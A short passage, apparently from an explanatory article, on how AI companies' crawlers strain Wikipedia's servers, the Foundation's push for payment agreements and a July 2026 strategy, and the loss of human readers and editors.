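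Wikipedia relies on donations rather than advertising, so money is less of a worry than it would be for a newspaper. But AI companies' programs put a heavy load on its servers, and Wales wants the companies to "pay their fair share". Several large ones have signed agreements, and Wikipedia has begun to block some that misbehave. Claessens (2026), in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*, reports that the Foundation set out a strategy in July 2026 to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots. Payments can cover server costs, but they won't replace a reader like Ramjohn, who looked something up in 2004, found it was wrong and stayed for more than twenty years.
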